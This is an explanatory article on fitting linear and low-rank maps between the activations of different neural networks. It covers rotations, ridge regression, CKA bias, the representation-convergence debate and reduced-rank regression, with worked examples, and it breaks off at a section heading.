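# Low-rank linear maps between the activations of different neural networks, and how transfer accuracy depends on rank

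## Activations, linear maps and rank

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called an activation. Two networks given the same sentence produce different activations, even when their answers agree. A linear map between them is a matrix of weights that turns an activation of one network into a prediction of the other's. Researchers fit such maps to measure what two networks have in common and to reuse tools built for one network on the other. The rank of a map is the number of independent directions it can carry, which can be in the thousands for maps between large language models. A low-rank map carries perhaps ten or a hundred directions and loses any information that lies wholly outside them.

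### Activations and the residual stream

Most recent work on these maps concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. Attention blocks then move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total that starts as the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each block takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its output back through another. The width of the stream (its number of coordinates) ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

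In work on language models, "activation" usually means the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for example, uses the vector at the last token of each text, a little under halfway through the network. Running n texts through network A gives a matrix X with n rows and d_A columns, where d_A is A's width. Running the same texts through network B gives a matrix Y with n rows and d_B columns. Corresponding rows of X and Y come from the same text, and a map between the networks is fitted using only this pairing.

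### The same information in different coordinates

There is no reason for coordinate 7 of network A to correspond to coordinate 7 of network B. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem that a transformer's activations can all be multiplied by any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) without changing the network's output for any input. We multiply the embeddings by Q, so that every activation x becomes xQ. We then multiply each block's input weights by the transpose of Q, which undoes the rotation before the block computes anything, and its output weights by Q, so that what the block adds to the stream is rotated like the rest. We also undo the rotation in the matrix that produces the final output. The normalisation step between blocks works as before, because it divides each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change.

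In some transformers, normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which breaks the symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues restore it by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, work out how the normalisation determines which linear changes of coordinates preserve the network's function. Any invertible change would preserve it if there were no normalisation, but only rotations and uniform rescalings do when there is.

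Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates stand out in trained transformers. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. The axes are therefore not quite arbitrary in practice, but this is no reason to expect a given axis to play the same role in two networks.

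The theorem covers a network and a rotated copy of it, so a perfect linear map between them exists by construction. It does not apply to two networks that started from different random weights or learned from different data. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this limit of their result, noting that normalisation constrains each model separately and cannot by itself ensure that two independently trained models differ only by a rotation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a linear map works between such networks. If their widths differ, as they often do, no invertible linear map exists between the two full spaces.

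### Maps, rank and a small example

A linear map from A to B is a matrix W with d_A rows and d_B columns. The prediction for an activation x is xW, so each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. An affine map adds a constant vector b, giving xW + b, because activations do not centre on zero. Most of the maps in this literature are affine, although people often call them linear. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

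The rank of W is the maximum number of linearly independent rows it has, which can't exceed the smaller of the two widths. If the rank is k, all the outputs xW lie in a k-dimensional subspace of B's space, however wide B is. A map of low rank can also be stored with fewer numbers. Between two networks of width 4,000, W has 16 million entries, but a rank-50 W can be written as the product of a 4,000-by-50 matrix and a 50-by-4,000 matrix, which have 400,000 entries in total.

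Suppose network A's activations have three coordinates. The first is 1 for a text about sport and −1 for one about politics, the second is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and the third is 1 for past tense and −1 for present. Let W have the rows (2, 2, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An activation x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) then maps to xW = (2x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ − x₂, x₃). Network B's activations encode the same three facts, but the first two coordinates each combine topic and sentiment.

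The singular value decomposition writes such a matrix W as USVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit directions in A's space, the columns of V are perpendicular unit directions in B's space, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values in descending order. Applying W to x multiplies the component of x along each column of U by the corresponding singular value, and the product becomes the coefficient of the corresponding column of V. The output is the sum of these scaled columns. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero. Setting all but the k largest to zero gives the rank-k matrix closest to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

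In the example the singular values are 2√2, √2 and 1, or about 2.83, 1.41 and 1. The first belongs to topic, which W sends along (1, 1, 0). The second belongs to sentiment, which goes along (1, −1, 0), and the third to tense. Cutting W down to rank 2 or rank 1 has these effects:

| Text | Activation in A | Full map | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, positive, past | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
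| Sport, positive, present | (1, 1, −1) | (3, 1, −1) | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Sport, negative, past | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Politics, positive, past | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, −3, 1) | (−1, −3, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) |

The rank-2 map preserves topic and sentiment exactly but loses tense, so the first two texts become identical. The rank-1 map also loses sentiment, so it sends all three sport texts to the same point, and only politics can be distinguished from them.

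Principal components describe a set of data points in a similar way. The first is the direction along which the points vary most around their mean, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. The most relevant points here are the predictions XW of the full map. If all eight combinations of topic, sentiment and tense are equally common, the predictions have variance 8 along the topic direction, 2 along sentiment and 1 along tense. The rank-2 map therefore keeps 10/11 of the variance, or about 91%, but loses all information about tense. A classifier for tense would do no better than chance at rank 2 and would be perfect at rank 3. This is a small example of the sudden rises in accuracy that some experiments report.

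In this example the singular directions of W coincide with the principal components of the predictions, because A's coordinates vary equally and independently. In real activations, some directions vary far more than others, so a direction with a small singular value in W can still account for much of the variance in XW.

How much the small components matter in real networks depends on what the activations are used for. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the activations of language models onto their principal components and deleted the smallest components, along with the corresponding weights. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks, so the smallest components were nearly dispensable for those tasks. But Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*,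 limited the rank of maps between image networks and found that the size of a component does not correspond directly to its information content, which makes variance an unreliable guide to which directions a particular use needs.

### Probes and steering vectors

To test whether a map preserves information, researchers usually apply a probe to its output. A probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property, such as topic or sentiment, from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations without changing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point measured.

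A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, but a linear classifier can use more of the information it contains. Probes measure this usable information, and this is the information that matters for linear maps too. A probe with weights v, applied to a mapped activation xW, computes xWv, which is also what a probe with weights Wv computes on A's own activation x. So, apart from the effects of limited training data, a linear map can preserve or lose what is linearly readable in A, but it cannot add to it.

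A steering vector is a vector added to a network's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. It is commonly computed as a mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that have some property minus the average over texts that lack it. Adding this vector pushes the network's behaviour towards the property.

In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best probe for a concept and the best steering vector for it were different directions. The best probes ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time. For truthfulness, though, adding the probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as adding the mean difference did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A probe becomes more accurate by discounting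 directions in which texts vary for irrelevant reasons, but this correction need not help steer the network. A map might therefore pass a probing test and do worse on a steering test, or the reverse.

### Why people fit these maps, and where they began

One reason to map one network's activations to another's is to compare the networks. Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two kinds of similarity. Representational similarity is a statistic computed from two sets of activations. Functional similarity is a stricter criterion, based on whether network B can do its task using network A's activations, and testing it requires a map between them.

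The other reason is to avoid rebuilding tools for each new model. A probe or steering vector built for one model doesn't work on another with different axes and a different width. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, compute steering vectors in a small model and map them into a larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, do the same with sparse autoencoders, which take more computation to build. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. By mapping an autoencoder from a smaller model and then training it further, they reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the map. Without further training,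 the mapped autoencoder performed poorly. They attribute this partly to rank, because the mapped autoencoder can detect and write only within a subspace whose dimension is at most the small model's width.

The idea of a linear map between models goes back to word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word from the words around it. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for English number and animal words formed nearly the same arrangement as those for their Spanish counterparts, up to rotation and scaling. They fitted a linear map on the 5,000 most frequent source words and tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors trained on small corpora, the nearest Spanish word was the right translation 33% of the time, and the right translation was among the nearest five 51% of the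 time. A baseline that compared spellings scored 13% and 24%. Training the vectors on billions of words raised the map's scores to 53% and 75%. The figure of almost 90% in their abstract applies only to the roughly half of the test words whose mapped vectors landed close to some Spanish word. Their best English-to-Spanish map on the small corpora went from 800 dimensions to 200, so its rank was at most 200. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, showed that the true map between two such spaces is linear exactly when analogies in one carry over to the other. The literature reviewed in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2019) found a weaker match between more distantly related languages.

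For image networks, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether separately trained networks really differ or only appear to. They connected the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another through a learned linear layer, an arrangement now called a stitched network. Without the learned layer, the error exceeded 99%. With it, when both networks were trained on the same images, the error was 43–50% depending on the depth of the join, compared with 43% for the intact second network. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and first tried to pair individual units. In the first layer, 17% of units had no partner in the other network with a correlation above 0.5, and in the fourth layer 92% had none.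 Linear mapping layers, which predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, worked well in the first two layers and poorly after that. Li and colleagues suspected the fitting procedure but could not fully explain the failure. Csiszárik and colleagues later overcame this by starting from the least-squares solution. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared low-dimensional subspaces, but that the particular directions spanning them differed between networks.

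If that is right, we should compare networks by measuring the size of their shared subspace rather than by pairing units one by one. In the three-coordinate example, a map needed one direction to carry topic, two for sentiment and three for tense. For real networks, which have thousands of coordinates, we have to find the number of directions by experiment.

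## Full-rank maps: least squares, ridge regression and rotations

To judge what a low-rank map loses, we need to compare it with a map of unrestricted rank. Most researchers fit one by least squares or ridge regression, or restrict it to a rotation. These methods differ in which relations between two networks they can represent, and the same map can score poorly on one measure and nearly perfectly on another.

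### Least squares and ridge regression

Suppose we have subtracted the mean from every column of X and Y. Least squares chooses the W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of the squared entries of the error matrix. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W, which is 2Xᵀ(XW − Y), must be zero, so XᵀXW = XᵀY. If XᵀX has an inverse, the solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

The entries of XᵀY measure how each coordinate of A varies with each coordinate of B. Multiplying by the inverse of XᵀX corrects for correlations among A's coordinates, so that information shared by several of them isn't counted several times. Csiszárik and colleagues write the solution as X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals the formula above when the inverse exists. When the inverse doesn't exist, many matrices fit equally well, and X⁺Y is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

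A least-squares map can rotate A's space, stretch some directions more than others, shear the space or delete directions. It cannot represent a coordinate of B that depends nonlinearly on A, for example through the product of two of A's coordinates.

It is also unreliable in directions along which A's activations hardly vary. Take a principal direction of X, and let s² be the sum of the squared components of the n activations along it. Least squares divides by s², which magnifies noise when s² is small. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the quantity being minimised, and the solution becomes

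W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Ridge divides by s² + λ instead, which multiplies each least-squares coefficient by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, a coefficient keeps 91% of its value in a direction with s² = 100 and 9% in one with s² = 1. No factor reaches zero, so ridge by itself does not lower the rank of the map.

Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. Murphy and Brostow scale it to the mean squared length of the source vectors, so that one setting has a similar effect in networks of different sizes. They point out that for very large λ the ridge map approaches XᵀY/λ. The best rotation is also computed from XᵀY.

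### Rotations

Let R be an orthogonal map between two networks of equal width. It preserves all lengths and angles. Finding the R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖² is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since R preserves lengths, ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖², and only the last term depends on R. We therefore want the R that makes the trace as large as possible. Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as USVᵀ. The trace then equals tr(SZ) with Z = VᵀRᵀU, which is the sum of each singular value times the matching diagonal entry of Z. Z is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity. That happens when

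R = UVᵀ

The rotation keeps the matched directions of XᵀY and discards the singular values, which hold the information about stretching.

In the three-coordinate example, the true map stretches topic most and tense least. The Procrustes rotation sends each property along the right direction in B but gives all three the same length. A positive text about sport in the past tense, which should land on (3, 1, 1), lands on (1.41, 0, 1). Over all eight combinations, the rotation explains 68% of the variance in B's activations, or 83% with one overall scale factor, while least squares explains 100%. The rotation still loses no information, and B's own probes for topic, sentiment and tense would classify every rotated activation correctly, because they depend only on which side of zero a text falls.

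If the widths differ, XᵀY is rectangular, but R = UVᵀ still works with the thin decomposition, which keeps only as many singular vectors as the smaller width. When A is narrower than B, R maps A's whole space into a subspace of B's without distortion. When A is wider, R removes some of A's dimensions and rotates the rest. ‖XR‖² then depends on which dimensions R keeps, so UVᵀ no longer minimises the error exactly. It does minimise the error if we first pad Y with columns of zeros up to A's width.

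Murphy and Brostow note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens or classes, determines a network's representation only up to an invertible linear map. Two networks could therefore learn the same thing but have representations that differ by a stretch or a shear, which a rotation can't correct.

### Preparing the activations

Subtracting the means of X and Y before fitting W is equivalent to fitting an affine map XW + b, with b = mean(Y) − mean(X)W. Without this step, the fit would use part of W to reproduce the offset between the two sets of points.

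Scaling matters most when one matrix maps several layers, because activations in transformers tend to grow with depth and the layers with the largest activations would dominate the fit. *Linear operators between language model families*, an undated collection of code and results, divides each layer's centred activations by their root-mean-square size and reverses the scaling after mapping. Whitening is a stronger correction that rescales A's activations to have equal variance in every direction, rotates them, and then gives them B's variances. The resulting map can stretch the activations, but only in ways that each network's own variances determine.

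Rows of X and Y must also correspond, which is difficult if the two models split the same text into different tokens. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each token of the receiving model with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the next one to end. The source activation then reflects the same text, sometimes with a few more characters. Murphy and Brostow avoid the problem by using only words that form a single token in all five of their tokenizers, which leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. A third solution is to take one vector per text, usually at the last token, but this gives far fewer rows than using every token.

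### Which layers to pair

A model with 16 layers and a model with 32 have no obvious correspondence between layers. The most common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 8 of the first model with layer 16 of the second. Another pairs layers that are the same number of layers from the output. Researchers can also compute a similarity score for every pair of layers, then use the most similar pair or average over the most similar pairs.

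Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn which source layers correspond to each target layer. For each prompt, their method, MATCHA, computes a table of weights with a row for every target layer and a column for every source layer. Each row's weights add up to 1 and determine how much each source layer contributes to that target layer. MATCHA then maps the mixture into the target's space with one matrix, shared by all layers, and applies a small feed-forward network to the result. The network makes the whole map nonlinear, so MATCHA's scores don't measure how well a linear map alone would work.

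They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of seven models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Their main measure was how often the true target activation was the nearest one to the mapped activation, among the test prompts:

| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regressions, relative depth | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| MATCHA's shared feature map, relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
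| MATCHA with learned layer weights | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Replacing the separate regressions with the shared feature map helped more than learning the layer weights when the models were similar in size, but less when mapping from a smaller model to a larger one. The learned weights mostly matched layers at similar relative depth, but each target layer used several neighbouring source layers, and keeping only the highest-weighted source layer made the results worse. Using the same weights for every prompt also made them worse, so a single table of layer pairs may not suit all inputs.

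Gorbett and Jana found a much sharper dependence on depth. They mapped activations between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in both directions at six depths, decoded answers to 100 multiple-choice questions through the receiving model's output layer, and scored them. Accuracy was zero at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the network. At the last layer, it rose to 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. However, their description suggests that mapped activations from the middle of the network went straight to the output layer. The receiving model's own middle-layer activations might fail that test too. Murphy and Brostow tested their maps by steering and found that they worked well about halfway through the network.

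### When "full-rank" is not full rank

A map fitted with no limit on its rank can still have a low rank if there is little data. Suppose we have 1,000 texts and both networks have width 4,000. If the 1,000 rows of X are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse solution is

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

Every column of W is then a combination of the 1,000 training activations, so the rank of this 4,000-by-4,000 matrix is at most 1,000, or 999 after centring. Any part of a new activation that is perpendicular to all the training activations maps to zero. Both results also hold for ridge regression.

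Multiplying the formula by X gives XW = Y, so least squares also fits the training data exactly, and would do so even if we replaced Y with random numbers. This effect weakens only gradually with more data. If Y is random noise unrelated to X and n exceeds d_A, least squares still explains an expected share d_A/(n − 1) of the training variance, which is about half for 3,000 texts and a width of 1,500. Only the fit on held-out texts is informative, and the held-out set should consist of whole texts because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

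The MATCHA comparison is an example. Sudakov and colleagues took one activation per layer from each of 1,030 training conversations, and set some of those conversations aside for validation. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smaller models, has 1,536 coordinates, so a separate regression for each layer pair had fewer examples than coordinates. MATCHA fits one shared matrix to all the layers at once, which may explain part of its advantage.

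Gorbett and Jana compared depths using 1.55 million token pairs, far more than either model's width. They report that the middle layers fitted the training pairs to machine precision, with a residual of about 10⁻¹². An exact fit to that many points would require an exact linear relation between the two models, which is hard to reconcile with the failure on test questions. The residual probably measures how accurately the solver handled the equations.

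### Rotations against unrestricted maps

In *Linear operators between language model families*, a rotation from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 explains 0.22 of the variance and an unrestricted linear map explains 0.46. The data come from about five million token positions in web text, so overfitting is not a concern. According to the project's notes, the scores measure the gain over a prediction from the current token alone. Ordinary variance explained would be high even between unrelated models, because any two models' activations depend heavily on the token just read.

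The project also fitted a single matrix to all the paired layers at once. It explained 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a separate matrix at each layer and 0.04 when the source model had random weights. The same matrix, without refitting, explained 0.39 on Wikipedia but only 0.17 on code. Across pairs of the six models tested, single-matrix scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.78. The two highest scores were for maps between Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, and the project has no explanation for them.

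Murphy and Brostow reached a more favourable conclusion about rotations, but they mapped a different kind of vector, the J-lens vector. A word's J-lens vector at a given layer is the direction in which a small change to that layer's activations most increases the network's tendency to produce the word, at that position or later. They compute it as Jᵀu, where u is the vector the output layer uses to score the word. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to the given layer's, averaged over many texts. The space of these vectors is the network's J-space.

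The study fitted maps on 6,000 words between 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, and tested them on 300 other words. It added each mapped vector, scaled to a standard length, to the receiving model's activations and checked whether the intended word became the most likely of 2,500 candidates. In late layers, the rotation matched or beat ridge on this top-1 test in 49 of the 56 pairs. But the rotation's average success was 97–99.5% across groups of models of different size, so a better map could have scored only slightly higher.

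Their other measure was stricter. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of the mapped vector on all the other words with the side effects of the receiving model's own vector. Ridge did better on this measure:

| Vectors mapped | Measure | Rotation | Unrestricted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B activations to GPT-2 | Variance explained | 0.22 | 0.46 |
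| J-lens vectors, middle layers | Top-1 success | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| J-lens vectors, middle layers | Rank correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| J-lens vectors, late layers | Rank correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Word activations | Rank correlation of side effects | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The type of vector cannot be the whole explanation, because rotations of ordinary activations also came close to ridge in the same study (last row). However, those activations were averaged for each word over many contexts. The GPT-2 comparison used activations in context and excluded the part that can be predicted from the current token, so it measured how well a map transfers context. Murphy and Brostow mostly measured how well a map transfers the relations between words, which may be easier.

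The measures also treat length differently. Variance explained falls for every direction that a map fails to stretch correctly, as in the three-coordinate example. Murphy and Brostow's measure is less sensitive to length, because they rescaled each mapped vector before adding it and a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. Stretching still matters somewhat, because it changes the direction of a vector that has several components. Whitening both models before fitting the rotation raised the side-effect correlation from 0.72 to 0.77 in late layers and from 0.78 to 0.84 in middle ones, which closed most of the gap to ridge. So most of what ridge adds in J-space is a rescaling of axes that can be computed from each model separately. A rotation's inability to rescale may matter more for activations, since Murphy and Brostow found coordinates with exceptionally large variance in the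 late-layer activations of 7 of their 17 models, but in the J-space of only 2. A rotation from Qwen's 1,536 coordinates to GPT-2's 768 also has to delete half the dimensions.

The small amount of data may also have helped the rotation. Some of the models have widths of around 5,000, so 6,000 words give ridge regression little more than one example per coordinate. A rotation has about half as many free parameters and cannot magnify noisy directions. In image networks, which have far fewer channels, Csiszárik and colleagues ran one network on the other's mapped activations and found that rotations and least squares gave the same accuracy in later layers.

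J-space rotations also work between language and vision, though less completely. Murphy and Brostow rotated vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never processed text. This raised the log-odds of the intended class relative to the others by 3.1, compared with 3.7 for ridge regression and 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. The rotation therefore recovered most of what a linear map could transfer, but only about a quarter of the effect of the classifier's own vector.

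### CKA and its small-sample bias

We can also compare two networks without fitting a map. The most common index for this is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For centred X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The same number results from comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ, the tables of inner products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is therefore high when the two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It equals 1 when the activations differ only by a rotation and a uniform rescaling, and 0 when no coordinate of A correlates with any coordinate of B.

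CKA can be below 1 even when a linear map is perfect, because stretching can lower the score. In the three-coordinate example, W maps A onto B exactly, but CKA is 0.76.

CKA is also too high when there are few samples. Suppose X and Y each have d columns, and their entries are independent random numbers with variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, one per input, so its expected square is n and the numerator of CKA is about nd². The denominator is about n²d + nd². CKA between these unrelated networks is therefore about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs and 0.89 when the width is eight times the number of inputs. The bias is usually smaller for real activations, which vary mainly in fewer directions, but it still makes wide networks look more alike. Gorbett and Jana used a few thousand texts and no bias correction to measure CKA between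 commercial text-embedding models, so some of the similarity they report (0.60 to 0.88) may be due to bias.

The excess comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which compare each input with itself and are large whether or not the networks are related. Debiased CKA removes this contribution, so unrelated networks score zero on average.

### Are networks becoming more alike?

The bias is central to a dispute about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks' representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if one is trained on images and another on text. As evidence, the researchers gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. The more capable the language model was, the more closely the similarities between its representations of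 captions matched the similarities between the vision models' representations of images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated this test on 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They identified two reasons why larger models score higher by chance. Larger models are wider, which raises CKA. They also have more layers, which gives them more chances at a high score because the usual procedure reports the highest score over all pairs of layers. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the highest score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones.

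After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's ten closest inputs that two models have in common. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is only about 1% and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on global geometry.

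Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of a maximum depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance levels, which need not be the layers where the models really agree. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 with model size into −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without comparing them. When they compared fixed layers, either the middle or the final ones, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

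*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) claims that global structure converges but distances do not. It measures global structure by the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so the tree adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

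Murphy and Brostow's results support some global convergence, at least among language models. They used debiased CKA and compared fixed depths, which avoids both problems that Gröger and colleagues identified. In late layers, agreement between the J-spaces of different model families averaged 0.78. This agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the distances between sentences in 16 language models. The rank correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Some of this gap is expected because distances between neighbours vary little and small errors can reorder them. Still, the gap suggests that language models share their broad layout of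 topics more than their fine distinctions, and least squares will mostly fit the broad layout because that layout accounts for most of the variance.

### Maps that work in only one direction

CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, but a linear map can work in one direction and fail in the other. If network A represents topic, sentiment and tense and network B represents only topic, a linear map can predict B perfectly from A but cannot recover sentiment or tense from B. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) proves a general version of this, defining the rank of an encoder (a network that turns a text into a vector) as the dimension of the space that its outputs span. An affine map can reproduce one encoder exactly from another only if the source's rank is at least the target's. If such a map exists and the ranks are equal, an exact map also exists in the other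 direction. Exact mappability therefore orders encoders from more to less informative, although some pairs cannot be mapped in either direction.

Gorbett and Jana found that accuracy depended strongly on which model was the source. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70 correctly and Llama-3.2-1B alone answered 42. When a linear map carried Qwen's final activations to Llama's output layer, the combination answered 69 correctly. When a map carried Llama's final activations to Qwen's output layer, it answered 28. Evidently the source model's final activations already largely determined the answer, and the receiving model's output layer only decoded it.

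The asymmetry is much weaker if we measure variance explained. In *Linear operators between language model families*, the map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 explains 0.437 of the variance and the reverse map explains 0.446, although Qwen is twice as wide. Because GPT-2 has only 768 coordinates, the reverse map's predictions span at most half of Qwen's 1,536 dimensions, and all the variance it explains must lie within that half.

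## Low-rank maps: reduced-rank regression and its alternatives

To find out how many directions two networks share, we have to find the best map between them at each rank limit. Researchers do this in several ways, which can keep entirely different directions at the same rank.

### Reduced-rank regression in three steps

Reduced-rank regression finds the matrix M that minimises ‖XM − Y‖² among all matrices of rank at most k. The model appeared in work by Anderson in 1951, and Izenman named it in 1975, according to *On estimation in the reduced-rank regression with a large number of responses* (2014). Neuroscientists now use it to study how activity in one brain region predicts activity in another. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain the method for that audience. The solution takes three steps:

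1. Fit the full-rank least-squares map W.
2. Compute the predictions XW and find their principal directions. Let V_k be the matrix with d_B rows whose k columns are the top k directions.
3. Set W_k = W V_k V_kᵀ.

Csiszárik and colleagues used the same formula for their low-rank least-squares maps between image networks.

Multiplying a prediction by V_k gives its coordinates along the k directions, and multiplying by V_kᵀ converts them back to a vector in B's space. The low-rank map therefore makes the same prediction as the full map and then removes everything outside the k directions. These directions are the first k predicted components, which generally differ from the principal components of Y. Even large variation in B's activations is absent from XW if it is unrelated to A's activations, so it uses none of the k directions.

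The solutions are also nested. Going from rank k to rank k + 1 adds the term W v vᵀ, where v is the next principal direction, and leaves the rest of the map unchanged, so one fit and one decomposition give the maps for every rank.

### The error at each rank

Let M be any matrix of rank at most k. We can write its error as

XM − Y = (XW − Y) + (XM − XW)

Squaring and summing the entries produces a cross term, 2 tr((M − W)ᵀXᵀ(XW − Y)). The least-squares map satisfies XᵀXW = XᵀY, so Xᵀ(XW − Y) is zero and the cross term vanishes. This leaves

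‖XM − Y‖² = ‖XW − Y‖² + ‖XM − XW‖²

Since ‖XW − Y‖² does not depend on M, we only need to bring XM as close as possible to XW.

The rows of XM lie in some subspace of B's space with at most k dimensions. The closest we can get to XW within a given subspace is the projection of XW onto it, and the squared distance is ‖XW‖² minus the squared size of the projection. Write the singular value decomposition of XW as USVᵀ, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and with v_j as the j-th column of V. The squared size of the projection is then the sum of σ_j²c_j, where c_j is the squared length of v_j's projection onto the subspace. Each c_j is at most 1, and together they add up to at most k. The sum is therefore largest when c_j is 1 for the k largest singular values and 0 for the others, which happens when the columns of V_k span the subspace. The projection is then XWV_kV_kᵀ, which is exactly what W_k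 predicts. The remaining distance comes from the singular values beyond the k-th:

‖XW_k − Y‖² = ‖XW − Y‖² + σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

In the three-coordinate example, with one text for each of the eight combinations of topic, sentiment and tense, the squared singular values of XW are 64, 16 and 8. The full map fits perfectly, so the error is 0 at rank 3, 8 at rank 2 and 24 at rank 1.

The formula implies that the training error never rises as k grows. The share of training variance explained is (σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/‖Y‖², so each new direction adds no more than the one before it. A jump in probe accuracy at a high rank therefore cannot come from a sudden gain in explained training variance. On held-out data, the error can rise with k, and a new direction can add more than the one before it.

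### Adding a ridge penalty

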